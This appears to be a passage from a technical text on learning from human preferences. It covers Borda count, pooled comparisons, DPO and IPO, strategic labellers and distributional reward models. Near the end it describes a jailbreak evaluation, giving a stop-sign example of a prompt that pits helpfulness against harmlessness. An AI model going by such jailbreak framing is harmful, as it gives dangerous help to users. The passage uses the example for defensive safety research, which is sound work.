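Borda count measures how much a person likes an answer by the share of alternatives that person ranks below it. A student who gains 10 from the grant information and a student who gains 0.1 both contribute one win. When there are many alternatives, the values a person gives them often form a bell curve. In that case, the share an answer beats follows an S-shaped curve as its value rises, flattening at both ends. Once an answer beats nearly all the alternatives, making it much better barely changes its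 count.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that Borda count and average utility give the same ranking if people's values for each answer vary around its average with the same distribution, independently between answers. Even small differences in average value must also change some choices. An answer with a higher average then does at least as well against every alternative as one with a lower average, so it has a higher Borda count. Random errors of judgement might meet these conditions. The grant example doesn't, because the value of including the information varies from -1 to 10 between students, while the value of leaving it out is the same for everyone.

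### Why more comparisons don't reveal the average

A better way of fitting the scores would not solve this, because different populations can produce identical anonymous comparisons. Consider two towns whose residents choose between answers A and B. In Northtown, half of the residents value B 3 points more than A and the other half value it 1 point less, so B is better by 1 point on average. In Southtown, half value B 1 point more than A and the other half value it 3 points less, so A is better by 1 point on average.

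If residents always pick the answer they value more, both towns split 50–50. An algorithm given only these choices has to give both towns the same ranking, which is wrong for at least one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues use these utilities to prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility, even from unlimited comparisons.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose more consistently when they care more, so the noise in one person's repeated choices between two answers reveals how strongly they prefer one. Pooling different people's choices destroys this information. Suppose 32.4% of a population prefers B by 4 points and the rest prefers A by 1 point. The first group picks B 98% of the time and the second picks it 27% of the time, so the overall split is 50–50, although B is better by 0.62 points on average. If the labels A and B are swapped, the split is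 still 50–50 but A is now better. Halpern and colleagues point out that this problem arises with any curved relationship between the gap in value and the chance of choosing an answer. The average choice would reveal the average gap only if the relationship were a straight line.

Shirali and colleagues extend the impossibility result to any continuous model of choice and any number of answers. In one proof, they multiply everyone's values by a large number such as 100, then add enough indifferent people that the original group makes up only 1% of the total. The average values stay the same, but each answer in a pair is now chosen between 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. The multiplier has no upper limit, so the splits can be arbitrarily close to even, and no fixed number of comparisons is always enough to find the right ranking.

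Pooled data look the same whether everyone is indifferent or the population is split into two equal camps, like the doctors and laypeople. We can tell these cases apart if we have repeated choices and know which ones came from the same person. An indifferent person asked twice will give the same reply half the time, while someone with a strong view will nearly always repeat their choice. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can be enough to identify the whole mix of preferences if those preferences have a simple enough structure.

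### The summary that nobody strongly wants

Shirali and colleagues give an example in which three equally large groups of readers judge summaries by their length:

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average value, and only group 3 puts it first, by one point. But it beats the short summary in groups 1 and 3 and the long one in groups 2 and 3. If readers always choose the one they prefer, the medium summary wins 67% of its comparisons and the other two win 42% each, so Borda count ranks it first.

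Shirali and colleagues instead assume that readers choose with Bradley-Terry noise. The medium summary still comes first, but only narrowly, winning 50.3% of its comparisons against 49.8% for each of the others. The example shows that the ranking can be wrong, but the practical effect depends on how decisively people choose. A policy that starts with all three lengths equally likely and trains with $\beta = 0.25$ would write medium summaries 89% of the time if readers were decisive and 34% of the time if they were noisy. If it were trained on the average values, it would write them 12% of the time.

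They call this "mediocrity promotion", though it could also be seen as a fair compromise, because the medium summary gives everyone 1 point, whereas the short one gives group 2 four points and the other groups nothing.

### How the choice of alternatives changes the ranking

An answer's Borda count also depends on which alternatives it is compared with. If some alternatives appear in the dataset more often than others, they count for more in the average. Uneven sampling produced a spurious winner in the three-group cycle, and it can change the ranking even when there is no cycle.

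In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one of two equally sized groups values answers X, Y and Z at 6, 1 and 4, and the other values them at 3, 9 and 4. Y has the highest average, 5, followed by X at 4.5 and Z at 4. If 2% of the answers in the dataset are Z and the rest are divided equally between X and Y, the fitted reward ranks Y above X. If Z's share is 4% instead, it ranks X above Y.

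Y narrowly beats X in direct comparisons, by 50.2% to 49.8%. But X wins 57% of its comparisons with Z, while Y wins only 52%, so each extra comparison with Z helps X. More data would not correct this, because the fitted scores are already the ones that unlimited data would produce. The ranking also depends on how noisy people's choices are. When all three answers appear equally often, X ranks first, but doubling the temperature of the choice model, which makes choices noisier, puts Y first. Neither the number of comparisons with Z nor the temperature affects the average values.

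Language models make this problem more likely because they tend to produce many versions of the same answer. If one idea has ten paraphrases and another has only one, people compare every other answer with the first idea ten times as often as with the second. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers with close neighbours. It keeps scores stable when near-duplicates are added to the dataset, but somebody still has to decide how to measure closeness.

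Shirali and colleagues used 19 surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, to test how often the choice of alternatives matters with real opinions. They divided respondents by party leaning and estimated how much each group valued each option from how often its members chose it. They then calculated the Borda ranking with all options equally common and searched for the smallest change in the options' frequencies that would change that ranking.

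The ranking could change for 306 of the 1,519 questions (20%), and the top choice for 136 (9%). In half of the changeable cases, it was enough to move less than 23% of the sampling probability from some options to others (a total variation distance of less than 0.23).

One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With equal sampling frequencies, Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, although it was each political group's second or third choice. Averaging the estimated values ranked "not at all likely" first. Moving 20% of the sampling probability changed the Borda winner.

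These results probably overstate how often the problem would occur by accident, because the search was for any change that would reverse a ranking, and even then most rankings survived. Shirali and colleagues also report that Borda count and average value agreed on most questions, possibly because the political groups often answered alike. The survey is also an imperfect model of preference training. Respondents picked one option from a list instead of comparing pairs, and those who said they were unlikely to buy an electric car were describing their plans, not judging the quality of an answer.

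### Incentives to misreport

Because every comparison affects the scores of other answers, labellers can sometimes get a result they prefer by lying. Suppose five people compare A, B and C. Three of them rank A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. Across all comparisons, B wins seven times, A six times and C twice, so B comes first. If two of A's supporters lie only about B and C, claiming to prefer C, then B drops to five wins and C rises to four, which leaves A in first place with six.

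Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, tested this weakness on more than 100,000 votes from LMArena, the website formerly called Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models with the Bradley-Terry model. They simulated insincere votes making up at most a tenth of the dataset, many of them on pairs that didn't include the model being promoted. Some models rose as many as 20 places in a ranking of 55. Moving up two or three places often took less than 2% of the votes. Adding ten copies of another, well-chosen model could also raise a model's rank, usually by one to seven places and at most by 15.

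A leaderboard is an attractive target for manipulation because a high rank brings publicity and money. Paid labellers usually have less reason to manipulate a reward model, but they can decide which answer to favour just by reading the answers, while a dishonest voter on LMArena first has to work out which anonymous models wrote them.

Changing the voting rule would not remove the incentive to lie. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study methods that keep each labeller's data separate. They show that a single labeller can, in the worst case, make one such method's policy almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating a preference about something that matters to nobody. They also prove that, with $k$ labellers, no method that makes honesty every labeller's best strategy can guarantee more than $1/k$ of the best achievable average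 utility, or 10% for ten labellers. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. By this theorem, any voting rule that makes honesty every voter's best strategy must either let one fixed voter decide or choose between two fixed options, and both can turn out badly for everyone else. Under extra assumptions, taking the median of the labellers' estimated preferences avoids the $1/k$ limit and leaves only a small incentive to lie.

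Honest labellers can also distort the totals if they have no settled view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that labellers improvise many of their recorded choices. Pooling gives these choices the same weight as ones that reflect a settled view. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent labellers, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistency was skewed in one direction, so more labels of the same kind would not average it out.

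### The case for Borda count

Borda count doesn't account for how strongly people hold their preferences, which hurts low-income students in the grant example but can also protect a population from its most extreme members. Suppose an answer is worth 1 point more than the alternative to 999 people and 2,000 points less to one person. Maximizing average utility would mean rejecting the answer because of that one person. Under Borda count, that person has one vote in a thousand. Siththaranjan and colleagues criticize Borda count in the grant example, but they also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

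Computing average utility also requires a common scale, on which 10 points mean the same for everyone, and comparisons don't provide one. Asking people how strongly they feel would supply some of the missing information, but it would also reward exaggeration.

Borda count tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. Halpern and colleagues note that this makes it good at finding compromises, but that critics object that it can favour bland answers over distinctive ones. Whether this tendency is desirable depends on the task, since a developer may want bland replies to political questions but probably doesn't want bland poems.

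A single reward function for people who disagree has to combine their preferences by some rule, and anonymous comparisons limit which rules are possible. Many voting rules award points according to an answer's position in each person's ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count is the only rule of this type that can be computed from just the percentages for each pair. Suppose one person ranks B over A over C and another ranks C over A over B. Every pair splits 50–50, and A gets no first-place votes. If they instead rank A over B over C and C over B over A, every pair still splits 50–50, but now B gets no first-place votes. A rule that counts first places would treat these cases differently, so it can't be computed from the pooled data, which are the same in both.

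Other kinds of rule remain possible, such as the Copeland rule, which ranks each answer by how many other answers it beats by a majority. Halpern and colleagues point out that developers already apply this rule, perhaps without realising, when they collect several labels per pair and keep only the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. In the earlier table of three answers, Copeland picks A, which also has the highest average value. But it still leaves out the grant information and picks the medium summary, because it too ignores how much people care.

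A developer who wants the chatbot to mention the grant therefore needs more information, such as each student's income or several choices from the same student. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a more modest method, distributional preference learning, which predicts a range of scores for each answer so that developers can see where hidden context may be affecting the result.

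## Training without a separate reward model

Direct alignment methods train the policy on the comparisons, with no reward network and no reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known one, DPO. It solves the policy-training step of RLHF in closed form, which turns preference learning into ordinary supervised learning. DPO still implicitly gives each answer a single score, so pooling comparisons from people who disagree has the same consequences as in RLHF.

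### From reward to policy and back

The derivation starts from the best policy for a reward function $r$ under the KL penalty:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating it would mean summing the numerator over every possible answer to the prompt, so the formula is hard to use as it stands. Rafailov and colleagues turned it round. If we take logarithms and solve for the reward, we get

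$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The first term depends on how far the policy has raised or lowered the answer's probability. This is the implicit reward. The second term is still unknown, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores. Subtracting one answer's reward from the other's removes $Z(x)$. Putting what is left into the usual loss for a reward model gives the DPO loss:

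$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the implicit reward calculated from the current policy $\pi$. Training adjusts $\pi$ to minimize the average loss over the dataset.

Suppose two answers each have a 1% probability under the reference policy, and training has doubled the probability of the first, which was preferred, to 2% and halved that of the second to 0.5%. The first is now four times as likely as the second, and the logarithm of 4 is 1.39. At $\beta = 1$, these probabilities imply that 80% of people prefer the first answer. At $\beta = 0.1$, they imply only 53%, and the policy would have to make the first answer about a million times as likely as the second to imply 80%.

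Each training step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is scaled by a weight that is larger when the implicit rewards are more wrong. The weight is 0.5 at the start, when the policy equals the reference policy. It is 0.88 if the rejected answer's implicit reward is 2 points higher than the chosen answer's, and 0.12 if it is 2 points lower. Without this weight, the language model degenerated in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments.

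They also prove, under mild assumptions, that log-ratios can express any reward function up to a constant for each prompt. Comparisons don't depend on those constants, so DPO can represent everything that an explicit reward model could have learned. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO and matched or beat PPO at summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

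### The same score and the same ranking

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, prove that RLHF and DPO have the same best policy even when people's preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, provided that a best-fitting set of scores exists. With pooled comparisons, DPO therefore ranks answers by Borda count, as RLHF does. Shirali and colleagues show that this ranking applies to the ratio of an answer's probability after training to its probability under the reference policy. So an answer that was very common under the reference policy can stay the most common even if others have higher Borda counts.

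Disagreement breaks the derivation at one particular step. Suppose the goal is to maximise the average reward across user types. The log-ratios of the best policy then give the average gap between two answers. But the share of people who choose an answer is an average of logistic curves, and DPO treats it as the logistic curve of an average:

$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[\sigma(\Delta_u)\big] \;\approx\; \sigma\big(\mathbb{E}_u[\Delta_u]\big)$$

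Here $\Delta_u$ is the gap for user type $u$. In the student-aid example, the answer that mentions the grant is better by 1.2 points on average, so DPO would recover the right policy only if that answer won 77% of comparisons. If students choose with Bradley-Terry noise, it wins 42% of them. DPO therefore fits a gap of −0.34 and trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often.

### Dropping the logistic assumption

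DPO also has trouble with one-sided results. If A beat B in every comparison, a larger reward gap always fits the data better. Training therefore pushes B's probability towards zero at any $\beta$, and the KL penalty no longer restrains the policy. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that small samples produce such results by chance. If 80% of people prefer A, three independent comparisons will all favour A about half the time. When a dataset has only one comparison for a pair, the split is always 100 to 0. An explicit reward model is less prone to this problem because developers regularise it, which keeps the gaps finite.

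Their alternative starts from a more general objective:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y \succ y')\big)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The alternatives $y'$ come from a fixed distribution $\mu$, and $\Psi$ can be any non-decreasing function. If $\Psi$ is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the solution is the same as for RLHF and DPO. Log-odds have no upper limit, so raising a win rate from 99% to 99.6% counts as much as raising one from 50% to 73%.

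Identity preference optimisation (IPO) sets $\Psi(p) = p$, so the policy simply tries to win as many comparisons as it can. This doesn't require preferences to come from scores. The loss for each comparison is

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

DPO rewards an ever-larger lead for the chosen answer, whereas IPO aims for a lead of exactly $1/(2\beta)$. If A wins eight comparisons out of ten, eight of them pull the lead towards $+1/(2\beta)$ and two pull it towards $-1/(2\beta)$, so it settles at $0.3/\beta$. For two answers that start out equally likely, the trained policies at $\beta = 0.25$ would be:

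| Share of comparisons won by A | Probability of A after DPO | Probability of A after IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 84% | 60% |
| 80% | 99.6% | 77% |
| 100% | 100% | 88% |

The first two rows don't compare the methods fairly, because $\beta$ means something different in each method and a smaller value would make IPO as decisive as DPO. The important difference is in the last row, where DPO goes to 100% whatever the value of $\beta$.

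Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed this on a toy problem with three answers and one comparison per pair, all consistent with one ranking. DPO always converged to giving only the top answer, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when $\beta$ was large. They left tests on language models to future work.

IPO does less to help people whose views lose in the pooled data. It directly maximises the share of comparisons an answer wins, which is the Borda count that DPO ranks answers by. If students always pick the answer that is worth more to them, a chatbot trained with IPO at $\beta = 0.25$ would mention the grant 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% for DPO, but it would still rank the grant answer as worse. IPO also cannot make use of a cycle. Every answer in the three-group cycle wins half its comparisons, so IPO does not move the policy.

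### What changes in practice

PPO trains on answers that the policy has just generated, while DPO and IPO train on a fixed set of answers that somebody has already compared. DPO and IPO are therefore simpler to run and need less compute, but training gives them no signal about answers outside the dataset.

Raheja and Pochhi describe a theorem about this difference, which says that methods that learn from a fixed dataset need it to cover the answers any policy might give, while methods that generate their own answers only need data that cover the best policy's answers. They use this to explain why PPO has outperformed DPO when the preference data were not diverse. Some developers narrow the difference by running DPO in rounds, each with new comparisons between the current policy's answers, although a person or a model then has to judge those answers.

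Raheja and Pochhi also note that the implicit reward is poorly calibrated for answers the reference policy almost never gives, because it divides by a tiny probability. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) avoids this problem by dropping the reference policy and scoring an answer by its average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word).

### Direct methods in robotics and control

In robotics and control, people compare trajectories, which are sequences of situations and actions. Researchers usually assume that people prefer the trajectory with more total reward. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023) instead assumes that they judge the quality of the decisions. Suppose one robot starts far from its goal and walks straight towards it, while another starts beside the goal and wanders off. If reward depends on closeness to the goal, the second trajectory may have more total reward,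 but a viewer may well prefer the first.

Regret is how much worse the actions taken were than the best available ones. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that a preference model based on regret is identifiable, meaning that enough comparisons would determine which behaviour is best. The proof holds even if people choose without noise.

Contrastive preference learning uses the fact that, in a suitable framework, the quality of an action relative to the best alternative is a logarithm of the policy's own probabilities. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) gives the version with a reference policy:

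$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha\log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

Here $A^*$ is the advantage of action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\alpha$ plays the same role as $\beta$. Summing these terms along each trajectory and comparing the totals gives a loss that trains the policy by supervised learning. If we treat a language model's whole answer as a single action, the sum has one term and the loss is the same as DPO's. The method changes what people are assumed to judge, but it still gives each trajectory one number.

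### Why implicit rewards generalise differently

A policy trained with DPO can also serve as an implicit reward model, because its log-ratios assign a score to any answer. It could in theory match an explicit reward model exactly, but several teams had found that implicit reward models were worse at ranking answers outside their training data. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated the cause. They trained both kinds from the same language models, with the same data and loss. The explicit model calculates its score from a hidden representation, the list of numbers the network uses to encode the prompt and answer. The implicit model calculates its score from the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

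One proposed explanation was that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good answers as well as recognise them, and writing is often harder. Razin and colleagues prove that it doesn't have to learn to write them. It can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every wrong one while the policy's total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If that probability starts at one in a million, a lead of 2 points at $\beta = 1$ requires raising it to at most about seven in a million.

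The results of an experiment were consistent with the proof. The task was to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. These routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward model picked the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs and the explicit reward model did so in 98.0%, but the implicit model generated no valid routes.

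Razin and colleagues also ruled out two technical explanations for the difference. An implicit reward depends on the hidden representations at every token, and an explicit one only on the final representation. But the difference remained when they gave explicit models all of the representations, and when they removed the reference policy from the implicit reward.

They traced this to implicit rewards depending more on exact wording than explicit rewards do. They worked out how one training step on a comparison changes the score of another answer, assuming that the hidden representations stay fixed. For an explicit reward model, the change depends on how similar the answers' representations are, and representations tend to reflect meaning. For an implicit one, it also depends on whether the answers contain the same tokens. Raising the probability of one word can lower the probability of another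 that could fill the same place, so a step that raises "certainly" can lower "definitely". Training on a good answer can therefore reduce the score of a paraphrase.

Razin and colleagues found an extreme case of this effect in a controlled test. The training prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, with four ways of agreeing as the preferred answers and four ways of disagreeing as the rejected ones. Both kinds of model learned these perfectly. When the answers were reworded, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

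They then trained six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on more realistic data, either general chat from UltraFeedback or mathematics from a dataset called RewardMATH. The table gives the average share of pairs that the models ranked correctly:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
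| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Differently worded mathematics | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Implicit reward models did much worse than explicit ones when the wording changed, but those trained on chat did about 10 points better on mathematics and code. It is therefore too broad to say that implicit models generalise worse, and Razin and colleagues don't explain the advantage on new subjects. Accuracy at ranking answers is also different from the quality of the policy that DPO produces. Still, a developer who wants a model to score other answers, for example to relabel a dataset in the same domain, has good reason to train an explicit reward model.

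### Correcting DPO for the spread of opinions

DPO's error is to treat the average of many logistic curves as the logistic curve of an average, so one remedy is to estimate the difference between them. Shirali and colleagues take the average reward across user types as their target. They argue that this is the natural choice because adding a constant to all of one type's scores leaves that type's choices unchanged, and only a weighted sum is sure to rank the answers the same way whatever constants are added. A rule that maximises the score of the worst-off type could pick a different answer if all of one type's scores rose by 100.

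Their correction adds the variance of opinion to the predicted share of people who prefer an answer:

$$P(A \succ B) \;\approx\; \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V$$

Here $\bar\Delta$ is the average gap between A and B, $V$ is the variance of that gap across user types, and $\sigma''$ measures how the logistic curve bends. Suppose half the population prefers A by 2 points and the other half is indifferent. The average gap and the variance are then both 1. For an average gap of 1, DPO's formula gives 73% support for A. The corrected formula gives 68.6%, close to the true figure of 69.0%.

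The variance can be estimated from repeated choices by the same person, but not from anonymous comparisons. If everyone picked A 69% of the time, a person asked twice would pick A both times in 47.7% of cases. In the divided population, the figure is 51.3%. The difference of 3.6 percentage points is the variance in people's probabilities of choosing A. Dividing it by the squared slope of the logistic curve gives an estimate of $V$.

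Shirali and colleagues prove that no estimator that minimises a sum of losses over anonymous comparisons can reliably recover $V$, however many comparisons there are. Pairs of labels from the same person are enough to recover it, even if the two labels are about different prompts. A network can learn from these pairs how one choice predicts another, and then estimate how often someone would repeat a choice.

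With this correction, the estimated gap in the divided population rises from DPO's 0.80 to 1.01, which is almost exactly right. The approximation is much less reliable when a few people care a great deal. In the student-aid example with noisy choices, the true average gap is 1.2, but DPO's estimate is −0.34 and the corrected version's would settle at about −0.55. With only two answers, the correction enlarges whatever gap the pooled choices show, so it increases the error when that gap has the wrong sign.

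The correction can change the ranking when there are more answers. Shirali and colleagues tested it on a small artificial problem with 40 possible answers arranged in a circle and three equally common user types, whose favourite answers were 10 places apart. The average reward was highest near the two outer favourites, but DPO ranked answers near the middle one highest. The corrected version favoured the outer two, and more strongly when the researchers made the correction larger than its theoretical value.

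### Learning only from unanimous votes

A more exact solution requires much more information. Suppose that one person of every user type labels each pair of answers, and that all types are equally common. The chance that everyone picks A is the product of their individual chances, so the odds of a unanimous vote for A over a unanimous vote for B are also a product:

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose } A)}{P(\text{all choose } B)} = \prod_u e^{\Delta_u} = e^{k\bar\Delta}$$

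Here $k$ is the number of types. The unanimous votes therefore determine the average gap exactly. Shirali and colleagues train only on these votes, using the DPO loss with the implicit gap multiplied by $k$. With enough data, this finds the policy that maximises the average reward, a property called consistency.

In the student-aid example, we can treat the population as five equally sized types, one that gains 10 points from the grant information and four that each lose 1. These gaps add up to 6, so unanimous votes favour the grant answer by $e^6$, or about 400 to 1. The method gets the right answer where DPO, IPO and the variance correction fail. But only about one sample in 190 is unanimous, and the rest contribute nothing.

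The result also depends heavily on the assumption of Bradley-Terry noise. Nearly all of these unanimous votes happen because four high-income students each pick the answer they like less. Under the model, each of them has a 27% chance of doing this. If they always picked the answer they preferred, there would be no unanimous votes. If their mistakes followed some other pattern, the votes would not generally be enough to work out the average gap.

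Shirali and colleagues prove that any consistent loss must ignore every sample with split votes if there are more than three user types, people follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the loss depends on the prompt and answers only through their probabilities under the policy and the reference policy.

For four types, the proof uses extreme populations in which one type is almost certain to choose A and another is almost certain to choose B, so their preferences cancel out. Every vote is then split, and only four patterns of votes are possible, depending on what the other two types choose. The loss must yield the correct average gap whatever those two types' probabilities are, which is possible only if split votes have no effect on training.

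More data is lost as the number of types grows. When each type is equally likely to choose either answer, a quarter of samples are unanimous with three types, but only 0.2% with ten. Developers therefore have to give up consistency, as the variance correction does, discard most of their data, or stop training the policy directly on people's choices.

### A simulation with three tastes in length

Shirali and colleagues tried the unanimous-vote method on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. They replaced the human labels with simulated ones from three user types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. For comparison, they also trained models on anonymous data in which a random type labelled each pair. They then measured how often each model's ranking of two test answers agreed with the average reward:

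| | One random type per pair | Unanimous votes |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 89.6% | 93.9% |
| DPO | 67.4% | 71.7% |

Both kinds of model gained 4.3 percentage points. However, this comparison ignores the number of labels used. For each pair, the researchers drew new votes from the three types until all three agreed, so they never discarded a pair. Each pair used at least three simulated labels, and more if the first vote was split. Real labellers would have had to provide all those extra labels, and with the same number of labels the ordinary method could have trained on more than three times as many pairs.

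The difference between the rows is about five times as large as the gain from unanimous votes. Even with the improved loss, DPO agreed with the average reward far less often than a reward model that ignored disagreement. Length is an unusually simple preference, so the difference may not be the same size for real opinions.

### Bringing the reward models back

Shirali and colleagues recommend separating preference learning from policy training. Developers would train a reward model for each user type, average the scores, and use the averages to relabel the comparisons. They could then run ordinary DPO on the new labels, which no longer contain disagreement between types. Every original comparison, including those on which the types disagree, contributes to the reward model for its type, so the method is consistent without wasting data. It still avoids reinforcement learning.

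If developers relabel the data by always marking the answer with the higher average as the winner, DPO again trains on one-sided results, in which a tiny advantage looks the same as a large one. Choosing the winner at random, with the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives for the gap between the averages, would preserve the size of the difference.

Averaging also needs a common scale, which comparisons don't provide. If two groups care equally but one labels carelessly, the careless group would choose less consistently, so it would get smaller gaps and less influence on the average than the other.

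The main drawbacks of using several reward models are the need to train and store them all and to find out which type each labeller belongs to. Personalised versions of DPO avoid averaging conflicting preferences by giving users different policies, but they also need some information about who made each choice.

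## Predicting a spread of scores and finding hidden groups

Averaging reward models across user types requires knowing each labeller's type, which preference datasets often don't record. Such datasets still contain evidence of disagreement. A reward model can predict a range of scores for each answer that is wider where judgements conflict. Other methods search for a set of policies or reward functions that together account for people's choices.

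### A distribution for each answer

Distributional preference learning replaces the single score with a probability distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues, who also proved the Borda count result, give two versions. In the first, the distribution is a bell curve, so the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each answer. The predicted chance that A beats B is the chance that a score drawn from A's curve is higher than one drawn from B's. If a person chose A, the loss is

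$$-\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(A)-\mu(B)}{\sqrt{\sigma(A)^2+\sigma(B)^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is an S-shaped function much like the logistic one. If A's mean is 1 point above B's, A should win 92% of the time when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64% when both are 2.

In the second, categorical version, the network gives a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores between 0 and 1. A's chance of winning is the probability that its score is higher than the other answer's, plus half the probability of a tie. This distribution can have two peaks, one for people who love an answer and one for people who hate it, while a bell curve has only one. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that repeated human ratings often form clusters or opposing camps. Its reward model predicted distributions with several peaks more often for examples on which raters disagreed more.

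Anonymous comparisons can reveal a spread of scores through how often an answer wins against opponents of different quality. In the artificial data that Siththaranjan and colleagues used to check the Borda count theorem, the alternative 0.9 was worth either 1.8 or nothing, depending on a coin flip. It won half its comparisons with 0.7 and half with 0.1, although 0.7 always beat 0.1. That pattern fits a wide distribution of scores for 0.9 but no single score. The trained models correctly predicted a large variance only for alternatives above about 0.8, where the coin flip mattered.

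However, the size of the spread has no fixed unit. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) points out that different combinations of means and variances can predict exactly the same choices. For example, doubling every mean and every standard deviation does not change the result of the formula above. The paper proves that two fixed reference points, called anchors, remove this ambiguity.

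### Disagreement and lack of data

A reward model's score for an answer can be uncertain for two reasons. The training data may contain few similar answers, in which case more comparisons would help. Or people may judge the answer differently, in which case the spread remains even with unlimited data. Distributional preference learning aims to measure only this second kind of uncertainty, so a narrow predicted spread does not guarantee that the prediction is reliable, especially for an answer unlike anything in the training data.

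To summarise how much hidden context affects a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues adapt a measure from regression called explained variance:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[\sigma(a)^2]}$$

The numerator of $r^2$ is the variance of the mean scores across answers. The denominator is that variance plus the average variance within each answer's score distribution. If the two variances are 3 and 1, then $r^2$ is 0.75 and, under the model, hidden context accounts for the other quarter of the variation. Doubling every score multiplies both variances by four, so $r^2$ doesn't change.

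### A test with two hidden criteria

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons in HH-RLHF. In the original data, a reward model could usually infer the criterion from the prompt, because most prompts in the helpfulness half were innocent requests and most in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the dataset by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the original labellers, it agreed with them 63% of the time. The experiment shows what happens when the criteria conflict strongly and the prompt doesn't indicate which one applies, conditions that need not hold in the original dataset.

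They trained reward models from a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Explained variance fell when the two kinds of label were mixed:

| Training data | $r^2$, mean and variance | $r^2$, categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the mixture, but the measure has no absolute threshold. The categorical model gave 0.53 for a dataset with one criterion, and the bell-curve model gave the same value for the dataset with two. A developer would need a comparable dataset without the suspected conflict to know whether 0.53 is low.

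The second test concerned jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Many work by making helpfulness conflict with harmlessness. For example, one asks for a Wikipedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The researchers took 187 such prompts, each with one safe and one harmful answer from ChatGPT or Claude, and counted how often a reward model scored the harmful one higher.

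A model that predicts a distribution can score answers cautiously, using a low quantile instead of the mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the 0.01 quantile, the score that an answer has a 1% chance of falling below. For a bell curve, this is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. If the harmful answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, its cautious score is about −1.5. A safe answer with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets about −0.2, so it now ranks higher.

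| Reward model | Training data | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
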